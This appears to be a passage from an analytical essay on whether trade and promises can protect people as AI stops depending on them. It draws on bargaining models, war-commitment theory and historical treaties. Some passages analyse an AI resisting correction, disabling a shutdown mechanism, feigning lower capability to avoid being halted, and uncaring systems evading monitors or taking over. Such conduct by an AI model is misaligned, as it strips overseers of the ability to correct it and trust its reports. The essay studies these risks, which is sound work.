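Norway is the best-known success. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and a critical press before anyone found oil there. The government invested its oil money in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the country's finance ministry, has warned that it is hard to say how far countries in very different circumstances could copy this. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a huge income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. But if oil provides about 30 per cent of the government's revenue,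 much of the other 70 per cent comes from people with jobs, and the government has never been able to do without them.

Alaska also had elections and courts before it set up its oil fund, but it is weaker evidence than Norway because it is part of a much larger country. Even if oil money had made the state government indifferent to Alaskans, the state could not have abolished elections without a fight with the federal government, which gets most of its taxes and soldiers from other states.

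Norway and Alaska support the idea that good institutions can prevent harm if they are in place before the oil wealth arrives. If so, some rich democracies would start in a better position than most oil states did. But these two cases were picked because they went well, so we can't infer from them how often strong institutions last, or whether they would survive once their governments no longer needed most people.

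### Acting while institutions hold

Many people reply to this pessimism that voters can act before they become powerless. Democratic governments can already regulate companies, break up monopolies, tax profits and support people who don't work. Voters who saw wages falling could demand limits on automation or a large public fund while their taxes, work and military service still mattered. Drago and Laine themselves accept that institutions and cultures have a lot of inertia, so a democracy would not collapse as soon as the incentives behind it changed.

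Brynjolfsson answers with the history of free trade. Economists argued that countries should open their markets to get richer, then use some of the gains to compensate people who lost out. In his account, the winners gained power and broke their side of the bargain, many workers ended up worse off, and their anger helped bring back tariffs. That is a good reason to be wary of relying on later compensation. But it also shows that voters who had lost out economically could still change government policy, though the tariffs did not give them the compensation they had expected.

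Competition between countries is a greater obstacle. Drago and Laine argue that a government that taxed its AI companies heavily to give everyone an income might fall behind those that let the companies reinvest the money. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more output a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by getting round it. If only some countries adopted such rules, the largest economies might end up as those where people had the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

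Voters still have some power now, but this view suggests that policies that keep people useful, or leave them in control of something valuable, would protect them better than a payment that a future government could stop. Brynjolfsson wants governments to stop taxing wages more heavily than capital, to fund training, and to encourage technology that makes workers more productive. These measures might delay the loss of leverage by many years, but companies would still replace workers once AI could do the whole job for less.

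Drago and Laine want many people to own and control AI. They oppose proposals to make AI safer by restricting it to a few closely guarded laboratories, because whoever controlled those laboratories would need nobody else. Terrorists and criminals could use widely available AI to carry out attacks, so Drago and Laine want researchers to build technical defences first. If those defences don't work, voters may have to either accept that anyone can misuse AI or leave it to a few owners who can ignore them.

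## Whether exchange can sustain people once AI stops depending on them

The four views disagree about what will happen as AI comes to need people less. Mohseni's 2026 preprint on bargaining between people and AI uses a model to calculate how much AI would have to need people for trade alone to keep them at their pre-AI baseline.

In the model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, which stands for things like land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. How well off people are depends on their share:

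human payoff = 1 − exp(−sx)

Here s is how productive the resources are in human hands, and exp(−sx) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −sx. The payoff is zero when people have nothing, rises quickly with their first resources and levels off just below 1. Before AI, people have all the resources (x = 1) and s is 1, so their baseline payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

AI raises s, so people need fewer resources to live as well as before. If s is 5, a share of 0.2 is enough, because 5 × 0.2 is again 1. Mohseni calls the share that restores the baseline x_h.

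The AI turns each unit of its own resources into κ units of whatever it is trying to produce, so κ measures its capability. It is fully productive only if people get enough to keep working and to maintain the institutions and infrastructure it uses. In the examples below, that takes a share of 0.1. If people get less, the AI keeps a fraction of its productivity, called its independence. Independence ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it loses no productivity when they stop working.

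Alignment is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on the human payoff rather than on its own output. If the two sides fail to agree, each can also harm the other, so people may lose part of their baseline payoff and the AI may lose part of its output. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems behave as if they were pursuing goals, and makes no claim about their inner lives.

### The most an uncaring AI would pay

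An AI with alignment 0, capability 100 and independence 0.7 produces 70 if it keeps all the resources and people do nothing for it. If it gives people a share of 0.2, they work and it produces 80. At a share of 0.3 it produces 70 again, so it has no reason to give that much. As long as people can't harm it, an uncaring AI never gives them a larger share than 1 minus its independence.

| Independence | AI's output without people | Limit on people's share | Human payoff at that limit (baseline 0.63) |
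|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | 95 | no deal | no deal |

An agreement can therefore leave both sides better off than they would be apart only while independence is below 0.8. In the last row, people would need 0.1 to keep working, and the AI would produce 90 with their help but 95 without it.

The AI's capability doesn't affect these limits, because raising κ from 100 to a million multiplies the AI's output with people and its output without them by the same factor. This supports the economists who say that people don't have to match AI's abilities to trade with it. But comparative advantage implies only that people add something to output, and here they must add more than a fifth of everything the AI could make.

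Even below 0.8, a good deal is possible but not guaranteed, and whether people get it depends on bargaining power. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power and people would lose half their baseline payoff if talks broke down. If the AI can make nothing without people, they get a share of about 0.36 and a payoff of 0.84. They fall below the baseline once the AI's independence passes about 0.63.

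If the AI has all the bargaining power, it gives people only the 0.1 share they need to keep working. Their payoff is then 0.39, although the AI still can't make anything without them. Farm horses were in much the same position in 1918. People do better if they have less to lose from a breakdown. If a breakdown took away only a fifth of their baseline payoff, they would refuse any payoff below about 0.51, and the AI would have to raise their share to 0.14.

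Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings. Terms that suited both sides existed in 62 per cent of them, but an uncaring AI agreed to such terms in only 37 per cent. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These figures aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the settings. But they suggest that people could lose out well before AI stops needing them.

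### Leverage from the ability to do harm

A fully independent AI with capability 100 gives up 20 units of output if it leaves people a share of 0.2. It will do so only if it would lose more than 20 units, a fifth of its full output, in a breakdown. People's leverage is the value of their work to the AI plus the loss they can impose on it. At independence 0.9, for example, their work is worth a tenth of the AI's full output, so they can get the same share if they can impose a loss of a little more than another tenth.

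The damage people can threaten has to grow with the AI's output. Suppose people receive 20% of what the AI produces. Sabotage that destroyed 30 units would deter an AI that makes 100 from taking that share, because the AI would gain only 20. It would do little to deter one that makes 1,000, which would gain 200. Salib and Goldstein's emergency mechanism for crippling chip production would remove a fraction of the AI's output instead of a fixed amount, so it would still deter a more capable AI that used the same chips.

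An AI that pays people only because it fears them would be better off if they did not exist, so it always has a reason to protect its chip supply or find another. An AI that depends on human work also has a reason to become independent, but in the meantime it gains from having people around.

### Competition among AI systems and among people

Several AI systems that needed human workers would bid against each other for them. If an AI that failed to hire people kept only 0.7 of its productivity (an independence of 0.7), each bidder would offer a share of up to 0.3. People would then get the most the table allows, instead of the least they would accept from a single AI. But at an independence of 0.9, no bidder would offer more than 0.1, however many there were. AI systems that are copies of one model, or that belong to one company, might also bargain as a single party.

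Competition among people reduces what they can get from an AI. Suppose an AI can't run without a certain power station, and either of two towns could staff it. Each town's payoff was 0.63 before AI and would be 0.40 without a deal. If one town asks for 0.60, the other can offer to do the work for 0.59, and they can keep undercutting each other until the payoff falls to 0.40. Mohseni shows that this happens however badly the AI needs the work. The towns could hold out for more only by acting together, as a union does.

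The same reasoning applies to chips. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This group stays above its baseline until the AI's independence reaches about 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anybody. To stay above their baseline, the other 95 per cent need an alignment of 0.81 when the AI's independence is only 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9.

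Mohseni gets this gap by assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If the majority matched the small group in both respects, it would need no alignment at independence 0.5. The example therefore illustrates what could go wrong if ownership of chips were concentrated, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. It also shows that people could be better off on average than before AI even if most were worse off. Some researchers want governments to keep AI in check by controlling the supply of chips. That would preserve human leverage, but the public would benefit only if whoever controlled the chips chose to share the gains or was forced to.

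### Why an AI might tax people instead of robbing them

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2025) is more hopeful about an AI that cares nothing for people. He assumes that it wants as many resources as possible and that no government is strong enough to punish it. In his example, it needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own and produce the zinc.

If rival AI systems control neighbouring areas, people can move away from an AI that takes too much. An AI that needs zinc next year then has reason to let its local producers keep enough to make them stay.

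A single AI that controls everything has a reason to leave people some of what they make, even if they can't escape it, because people who lose everything produce little afterwards. Suppose it can either seize everything, getting 100 this year and 20 in each later year, or take a tax of 40 every year. Taxing gives up 60 now and gains 20 a year afterwards, so it is the better choice if the AI values each year's income at more than 75 per cent of the previous year's. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient, since they have no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that designing them to be short-sighted, as some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful one more likely to rob people.

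Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to steal from people. They could respond by producing only what they themselves consume, leaving almost nothing worth stealing. An AI that wanted more zinc, for example, would have to pay for it in advance. Thompson adapted this argument from research on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

Each of these arguments assumes that people make something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Suppose the AI could seize the mines and run them itself, so that robbery brought 100 now and 60 in each later year, compared with 40 a year from the tax. It would then rob people however patient it was. Thompson accepts that the AI might be better than people at producing zinc, but relies on comparative advantage to make people's output worth having anyway.

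His standard of success is also much lower than Mohseni's. He asks whether people would avoid catastrophe, and a heavily taxed population could survive but be far poorer than before AI. He treats enslavement as a version of the taxing case, because a slave owner also has a reason to keep people productive.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

A fully independent AI that has nothing to fear from people gives them resources only if it cares about them. Suppose they have a share of 0.2 and the AI is deciding whether to give them slightly more. Each extra unit of resources would cost it κ units of output. The same unit is worth s/e to people, because that is the slope of their payoff curve at the baseline. When s is 5, it comes to about 1.84. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it leaves people above the baseline only if its alignment is greater than:

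κ / (κ + s/e)

| AI's capability (κ) | Productivity in human hands (s) | Alignment required |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.73 |

An alignment of 0.98 means that the AI values a unit of human payoff about 54 times as much as a unit of its own output. At 0.73, the ratio is only 2.7. These numbers depend on the units we choose for the two payoffs, so 0.98 has no meaning by itself. Whatever the units, the required alignment approaches 1 if κ keeps growing and s stays fixed.

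More bargaining power for people would make little difference. When s is 5, an AI with capability 100 needs an alignment of at least 0.97 for both sides to be better off together than apart, under any rule for dividing the resources.

Training might also produce an AI that cares about the wrong thing, such as customers' satisfaction scores. If its alignment with those scores is 0.98 but the scores reflect only a tenth of any change in people's welfare, it behaves like an AI whose alignment with people's welfare is 0.83.

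Caring about people can also put AI systems at a disadvantage. Suppose AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and the caring ones leave people 0.2 of their resources. Systems that leave people nothing will spread faster unless somebody penalises them by more than 0.2 on average. If monitors catch these uncaring systems half the time and take half of what they have, the average penalty is 0.25 and they die out, but if monitors catch only 30 per cent of them, the penalty is 0.15 and they take over. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, even the stricter monitoring fails once more than a fifth of the population is uncaring.

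Companies currently decide which models to copy and which to retire, so the spread of AI systems is more like animal breeding than evolution in the wild. Mohseni counts both retirement and the loss of customers as penalties. The result therefore applies most clearly to a future where developers can't tell caring models from uncaring ones, or where models control their own copying.

### The assumptions behind the pessimistic result

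The claim that alignment must be nearly perfect depends on the idea that as an AI becomes more capable, extra resources become increasingly valuable to it relative to their value to people. Mohseni calls this the premise of insatiable goals. It is plausible for an AI with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but less plausible for one that runs a hospital, because it needs only limited resources to do that well.

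Mohseni tested the premise by rerunning the 16,384 combinations with goals whose value doesn't grow with capability. In the combinations that were worst for people, the AI depended little on people and had strong bargaining power, and people stood to lose heavily from conflict. The median alignment required in those combinations fell from 0.98 to 0.51. No combination needed more than 0.9. With such goals, an AI would still have to care about people, but developers would have far more room for error.

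If AI systems remain tools, people will be bargaining with whoever controls them. Alignment then means how much those controllers care about everyone else. The controllers may have open-ended goals of their own, such as a larger market share or more power than their rivals, so keeping AI systems obedient doesn't remove the problem.

Even an AI with a modest goal could come into conflict with people over control, because it has a reason to resist correction that would stop what it is doing. Suppose control makes up a fifth of what people value and the AI's goal is fully satisfied. The AI would then need an alignment of at least 0.33 to accept human oversight that would correct it 10 per cent of the time, and at least 0.82 if oversight worked well enough to correct it 90 per cent of the time.

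An AI that doesn't need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni accepts that if it can get everything it wants without touching what people have, they lose nothing when talks break down and keep their payoff of 0.63. Barnett compares this future to the life of hunter-gatherers, and it would be acceptable. The model represents it poorly because the total is fixed at one unit, so everything the AI gains comes out of what people had. An AI that got its energy from unused deserts would add to the total. But even a peaceful AI could outbid people for energy and land, as Noah Smith concedes.

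Growth doesn't give an independent AI a reason to support people if it doesn't care about them and has nothing to fear from them. Many optimists expect growth to make people so cheap to support that nobody would bother to stop, and if s rises to 100, a share of just 0.01 does restore the baseline. But the AI would still gain nothing by giving up that share. Growth also doesn't help much while the AI still needs people. If people still need a share of 0.1 to keep working, the limit on independence rises only from 0.8 to 0.9. At independence 0.95, the AI would not give up 0.1 to keep them working, and a share of 0.01 would not be enough to keep them working.

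Growth helps much more if the AI cares somewhat about people. When s rises as fast as κ, the alignment required stays at 0.73 instead of approaching 1. The two could rise together in entertainment or medicine, where better technology can give people far more from the same resources. This seems less likely for food and living space, since technology can reduce the land and energy a person needs only up to a point.

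Finally, Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, as they have since 1800, in which case exchange could support them indefinitely. In biology, some dependence lasts and some ends. Mitochondria, which supply most complex cells with energy, began as separate organisms and have lasted because their hosts still need them. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing their essential work. Even the mitochondria that survived came largely under their hosts' control, because most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus.

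### How far AI depends on people now

The most detailed figures cover only AI research and come mainly from companies measuring themselves. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

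According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks collected from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated the level of automation. An AI's ratings of its own contribution are weak evidence for an exact figure such as 26 per cent, but a rise from under 1 per cent in six months is probably too large to be only a rating error.

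OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar figures. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents produced, and people still set the research priorities.

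An Anthropic study of its own workforce also found heavy use of AI combined with heavy dependence on people. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that these agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the company also tripled in size within a year and was still hiring more technical staff, though a shrinking share of them were juniors.

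The best outside check comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast in October 2026 as they were between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It also found that staff mainly used the models as assistants, not replacements. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

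None of these figures measures independence in Mohseni's sense. An AI could lead 90 per cent of a company's research and still have independence close to zero if the work stopped when people went home. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. If people have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast, however quickly the AI does the rest.

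However, some of this dependence is a choice. Claude needs a person to review its code partly because Anthropic requires it. The company could drop that rule if it trusted the model more or feared that a competitor was getting ahead. By contrast, a data centre needs electricians to repair its wiring whatever the company's policies are.

AI depends on people most for that physical work. People build the data centres, run the power stations, staff the chip factories and mine the metals that all of these need, so an AI laboratory without any human researchers would still need a huge number of people outside it. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures cover this work. OpenAI expects computing power to become a bigger limit on research as AI removes other bottlenecks. Anthropic has considered whether shortages of energy and chips might stall progress, according to The Decoder, but thinks this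 unlikely.

AI's independence from people is probably very low today over any period longer than a few months. Servers might run for a while without staff, but nobody would replace the parts that failed. By Mohseni's test, people as a whole are a long way from the limit of 0.8. Most individuals still have little leverage over AI because they don't supply anything it uses, and others with the same skills can usually undercut those who do.

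### Measurements that would settle the question

Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is. The most direct test would be to withhold human help and see how much useful work continues. A company could leave its research agents without human input for a day, then a week, then a month, and compare their output with that of a normal period. If they maintained 80 per cent of their usual output for a month, that would show that research had become largely independent of people, though the chip supply might still depend on them.

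For chips, power and construction, the useful figures would be the hours of human work behind each new chip and each megawatt of computing capacity. Averages could mislead here too. If machines took over 99 per cent of the hours but production could not continue without the 1 per cent that only people could do, AI would still depend on people almost completely. Researchers would therefore need to identify the essential steps and count how many separate groups could carry out each one, which would show who had leverage.

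Researchers could also test the assumptions about alignment and growth. They could measure whether the amount of land and energy needed for a decent human life is falling as fast as AI's demand for them is rising, and whether AI systems stop acquiring resources once they have enough to finish a task.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is a poor way to measure its effect on progress. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In informal polls that October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, far above METR's estimate of 1.9 times for the company's overall progress. Speed on individual tasks differs from overall progress, but a gap this wide is a reason for caution about such self-reports. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research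 centre CSET, concludes that the evidence is too thin to forecast how far automated AI research will go, and that almost all of it comes from what companies choose to release.

AI systems might also distort the results. Mohseni shows that a highly capable AI has a reason to appear less capable if people would otherwise halt it, whether or not it cares about them. Payrolls, electricity use and the number of workers at a chip factory would be harder for it to fake than its test score.

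## Whether agreements made now would be kept by a stronger party later

AI still depends on people for its chips, its electricity and much of its research, so people could use this leverage now to obtain promises. An AI company might promise everyone a share of its profits, for example, or an AI system with its own goals might promise to leave people enough land and energy. But whoever makes such a promise may be far stronger when the time comes to keep it. This is a commitment problem, in which a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, even when both sides would gain from a binding promise.

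In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained how this problem can lead to war between states. War destroys lives and property, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that rational leaders can still fail to reach one because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by bluffing. They can also fail because one side would later have a reason to break the settlement.

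Suppose a state is weak this year but will be strong next year. To avoid a war now, it offers its rival generous terms for ever. But next year it will be able to demand more, and the rival will have to give in because its chances in a war will be much worse. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack now to avoid having to accept worse terms later. It may do so even if it understands the other side's motives perfectly and doesn't expect to be attacked.

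Fearon gives the example of 1914, when German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing strength. Russia had rival interests in the Balkans and might have liked to promise restraint there in return for peace. But a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder, and nobody could have made it keep its word. Fearon claims that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

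Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. The answer depends on the surplus from peace, which is whatever a war would destroy. Suppose a war would destroy a fraction d of everything the two states are dividing, and both care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state does better to fight now if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than:

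d / (1 − d)

If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the limit is 0.25. A fall from 60 to 30 per cent would exceed that limit and lead to war, but a fall from 60 to 40 per cent would not. If war would destroy half of everything, the limit is 1, and no fall is large enough to lead to war.

The speed of the change also matters. Powell discusses another of Fearon's models, in which two states bargain over land that itself gives military strength. If each small transfer changes the odds of winning only slightly, they never fight. The rising state takes a little more each time, but never so much that the other would rather fight. A slow shift in power is therefore more likely to be peaceful, but the weaker side still ends up with less. People who lost influence to AI slowly might likewise never reach a point where resisting seemed better than giving up a little more.

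### A promise that would leave both sides better off

Suppose people and AI each get 50 units of output now, and people can still halt further AI development. If people let it continue, total output will grow to 300, but they will lose the ability to halt it and will get only 30. "AI" here can mean either AI systems with their own goals or their owners, because the arithmetic is the same.

| | People | AI | Total |
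|---|---|---|---|
| People halt development | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Development continues without a binding promise | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Development continues and AI keeps a promise of 60 | 60 | 240 | 300 |

Suppose people would get 30 units of output if AI development continued and 50 if they halted it. They therefore halt it, and the world loses 200 units of output. The AI would much rather give people 60 and keep 240 than be left with 50. But once people can no longer halt development, the AI gains another 30 by breaking its promise. People can foresee this, so an offer of 60 won't change their minds unless something forces the AI to honour it.

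Having the AI promise more doesn't solve the problem. If people thought the AI had an even chance of keeping its word, and they would get 30 if it didn't, they would reject a promise of 60, worth 45 to them on average, but accept a promise of 120, worth 75. However, the AI would gain 90 by breaking the larger promise instead of 30, so people would have more reason to expect it to cheat.

The AI could also pay in advance. If it handed over its whole 50 this year, people would get 100 now and 30 in each later year, compared with 50 every year if they halted development. Over three years they would get 160 instead of 150, so the offer would be worth accepting. Over four years they would get 190 instead of 200, and the gap would widen each year after that. Powell explains why such payments can fail. Even if a temporarily weak party gives away everything it has today, that may not be enough to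 buy off its rival. The rival may need concessions over many years, and the weak party will soon be strong enough to stop making them. People could invest the advance payment, but then they would depend on the AI to respect their investments.

Fearon suggests that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. An AI company could similarly leave control of its chip supply with a public body. If that control let people bargain for more than 50 later, they could allow development to continue without trusting anyone's promise.

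People also have a commitment problem. If they could bind themselves to shut AI down whenever their income fell below 50, the AI would have a reason to keep paying them. But the AI would also have a reason to disable the shutdown mechanism, and people might not carry out the threat if a shutdown would leave them with even less.

Mohseni proves a general version of this result. If an AI can bind itself to future terms, people will halt development only when there is no deal that both sides would prefer to halting. He adds that the two sides must bargain over those terms, so the terms depend on how strong each side is at the time. In the example, both sides start with 50 and continuing adds 200, so the Nash bargaining solution gives people 150. If they wait until they can't halt the AI, they get 30. Mohseni therefore recommends setting binding terms while people can still halt the transition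 to more capable, independent AI.

The example treats people as a single party that can halt development at any time, but an actual halt would need rival companies and governments to cooperate. If an attempt had only an even chance of working, people could expect 40 without a deal (the average of 50 and 30) and the AI could expect 160. The surplus from a binding deal would then be 100, and people would get 90 instead of 150. So uncertainty about whether people could halt AI would weaken their position long before they lost the ability to do it.

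An AI that cared enough about people would not need to bind itself, but Mohseni finds that moderate care can make matters worse. It may improve the terms people get now without ensuring good terms later, so they have more to lose by continuing development. In his numerical example, people wastefully halt development in more cases when the AI cares moderately than when it doesn't care at all. The problem disappears only when the AI's alignment is close to perfect.

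### Why people and AI might fail to reach a deal

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Salib's co-author Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's reasoning to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can plan strategically and have goals that conflict with human ones. He leaves out far stronger systems because they would have little reason to bargain.

Goldstein expects the commitment problem to be especially severe with AI. Developers can keep making AI more capable by adding data and computing power, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI systems might speed up their own improvement. According to Powell's analysis, a sudden jump is the most dangerous kind of change because it leaves no time to adjust the terms gradually.

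Some of the most likely disputes would also be over concessions that shift bargaining power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting an AI improve itself would weaken people too. Neither side could make its concession without inviting further demands. Fearon describes a similar dispute in 1939, when the Soviet Union wanted a few tiny islands from Finland. The Finns refused partly because they couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the dispute led to a bloody war.

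Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about who would win a war. Scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and people can't easily work out how an AI system reaches its decisions. He accepts that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. But he thinks many people would be overconfident because they assume that AI systems will always be docile.

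Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects fighting to leave it with 56 per cent of the original total (0.7 × 80). No division of the total can give both sides that much, so they fight, even though at least one of them is overestimating its chances.

A war between humans and AI systems might also be harder to limit than one between countries. Armies sometimes spare cities and civilians because they want the enemy to spare theirs. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that each side would have something the other could agree not to attack.

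Goldstein's other proposals include better measurement of AI capabilities, more trade between people and AI, and political rights for AI systems in democracies. He also proposes limiting how fast AI improves. This fits Powell's analysis best because it could turn a sudden shift in power into several smaller ones. But it would give up some of the gains from growth, and somebody would have to enforce it on every developer. Goldstein gives good reasons why peace between people and AI could be fragile, but his evidence comes almost entirely from wars between humans, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a war with AI is.

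### Treaties with Native American nations

The United States made hundreds of agreements with Native American nations while its power was growing quickly. *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014) summarises the findings from a comparison of the texts of about 600 of them, dating from 1784 to 1911. The full study, *U.S. treaty making with American Indians*, appeared in 2012.

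Spirling used software to measure how similar the treaties' wording was. He combined this with typical examples from historical sources to rank the treaties on a scale by how harsh their demands on the tribe were. He then looked at when the average treaty became harsher.

Spirling found that the terms of US treaties with tribes became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He found little sign that the terms changed as a result of Congress taking away the president's power to negotiate treaties with tribes in 1871, which historians had seen as a possible turning point. He concludes that when one side has overwhelming economic and military power, it makes little difference to the weaker side which institutions handle the negotiations.

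The timing supports this conclusion, but other things also changed in the 1820s, and a study of wording can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of relative power. Spirling's result also addresses only half of the commitment problem, because it shows that a growing power asks for more in new agreements, but he didn't measure whether the United States kept the treaties it had signed.

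*Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how early treaties failed to stop settlers from moving onto tribal land. When settlers invaded one Shawnee chief's territory, he confronted them peacefully, carrying an American flag and a copy of the treaty that secured his rights, and the Kentucky militia killed him. The federal government had made the promise, but settlers and a local militia broke it. An AI company's promise could fail in the same way if it didn't bind the company's rivals or later AI systems.

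The tribes' situation differs from that of people facing AI in at least two ways. The tribes could not halt the growth of the United States, whereas people still build AI and can influence its goals. The United States also wanted the land where the tribes lived, while an AI might find much of what it needs elsewhere. These differences favour people only while people can control AI development or AI has no use for what they own.

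### The vote as a lasting concession

The spread of voting rights is a more hopeful example. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) explain it as a concession that ruling elites made under the threat of revolution. An elite could have offered poor people money instead, but it would have had little reason to keep paying once the threat passed. The vote gave poor people a lasting say over taxes and spending, so they didn't have to rely on the elite's promise.

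Powell shows that this theory and Fearon's account of war share a mechanism. In both, a temporarily strong group must decide whether to use its strength now or accept promises that the other side may later break. The vote helps because it changes who will hold power later. This gives people a reason to use their present leverage to get control over something AI needs, rather than a promise of income.

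The theory explains why an elite might share power, but an elite that has shared power may later take it back. Acemoglu and Robinson have also modelled coups in which this happens.

The comparison between AI and extending the vote is weakest on enforcement. New voters could still strike, withhold taxes or rebel if the elite broke its promises, whereas people who gained a say over AI might lose all of this leverage at once.

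### Who would enforce a promise

Hanson, Salib and Goldstein all want people and AI systems to live under shared law, but court rulings would have little effect if AI systems ran the police and chose not to enforce them. Mohseni concludes that alignment is still necessary even with such law, and that the important question becomes whether the enforcer is aligned.

American courts have kept a rule that favours tribes in treaty disputes, but the rule has not always protected them. According to *Indian Canon Originalism*, the Supreme Court first announced in 1832 that unclear wording in treaties with tribes should be read in the tribes' favour. Judges still apply this rule, well over a century after the tribes lost their military strength. But it could do little for the Cherokee when the government wanted their land and controlled the army. Federal troops forced most of them off their land in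 1838, even though they had won a major case against the state of Georgia in 1832.

Reputation can enforce an agreement without a court, because others may refuse to deal with a party that cheats. In the example, the AI gains 30 by breaking its promise, which is a ninth of the 270 it ends up with. If it lost more than 30 because other AI systems stopped trading with it, it would do better to keep its word. Guive's argument that AI systems would protect human property relies on this kind of penalty.

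*AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that many of today's commitments depend on the parties expecting to deal with each other again. Fearon argues that repetition can't help if cheating permanently removes the victim. He compares this to two gunmen who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim can't retaliate, so only bystanders could punish the killer, and they might not care.

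Dispersed ownership would give many people shares in AI companies or in the chips that AI runs on. They would then own a source of income instead of relying on someone's promise to provide one. If share registers and courts still worked, a very large number of owners would resist an attempt to take the shares back. Once AI systems controlled the machines, though, a shareholder's legal title, like a promise of income, would depend on somebody enforcing it.

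Physical control over chips would protect people better than a right to the profits, but it is hard to spread widely. Thousands of separate owners would undercut one another. If they acted through a single organisation, they would need a way to hold it to its promises, such as regular elections.

The last possibility is to build the promise into the AI system itself, so that it either doesn't want to break its word or can't. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that advanced AI systems might be much better than people at making credible commitments. A system could, for example, copy itself and let the other side inspect the copies. The agreement wouldn't need a police force to enforce it if the inspection were reliable and the system couldn't change afterwards.

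People would have to know that the copy they inspected matched the running system, and that the system would behave the same way once it was powerful. They would also need the constraint to carry over to any new system it built. If they relied on other AI systems to check all this, those systems would become the enforcers. Mohseni counts a constraint inside an AI as a form of alignment, so developers who could build a lasting one would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem.

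The AI could also use binding commitments to bargain harder. In the example, it could commit to offering people 51 and no more. They would accept, because halting would give them only 50, and the AI would keep 249 of the 300. Center on Long-Term Risk warns that two parties might commit to incompatible demands and end up in a conflict neither wanted. People would therefore gain most from this technology if they agreed fair terms before the AI could use it to make demands.

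### Promises made to AI systems

For now, people are usually the stronger party, so AI systems are the ones with reason to doubt a promise. A company might still want to promise to preserve a system, or to spend money on something the system values, in return for an honest account of the system's abilities and goals.

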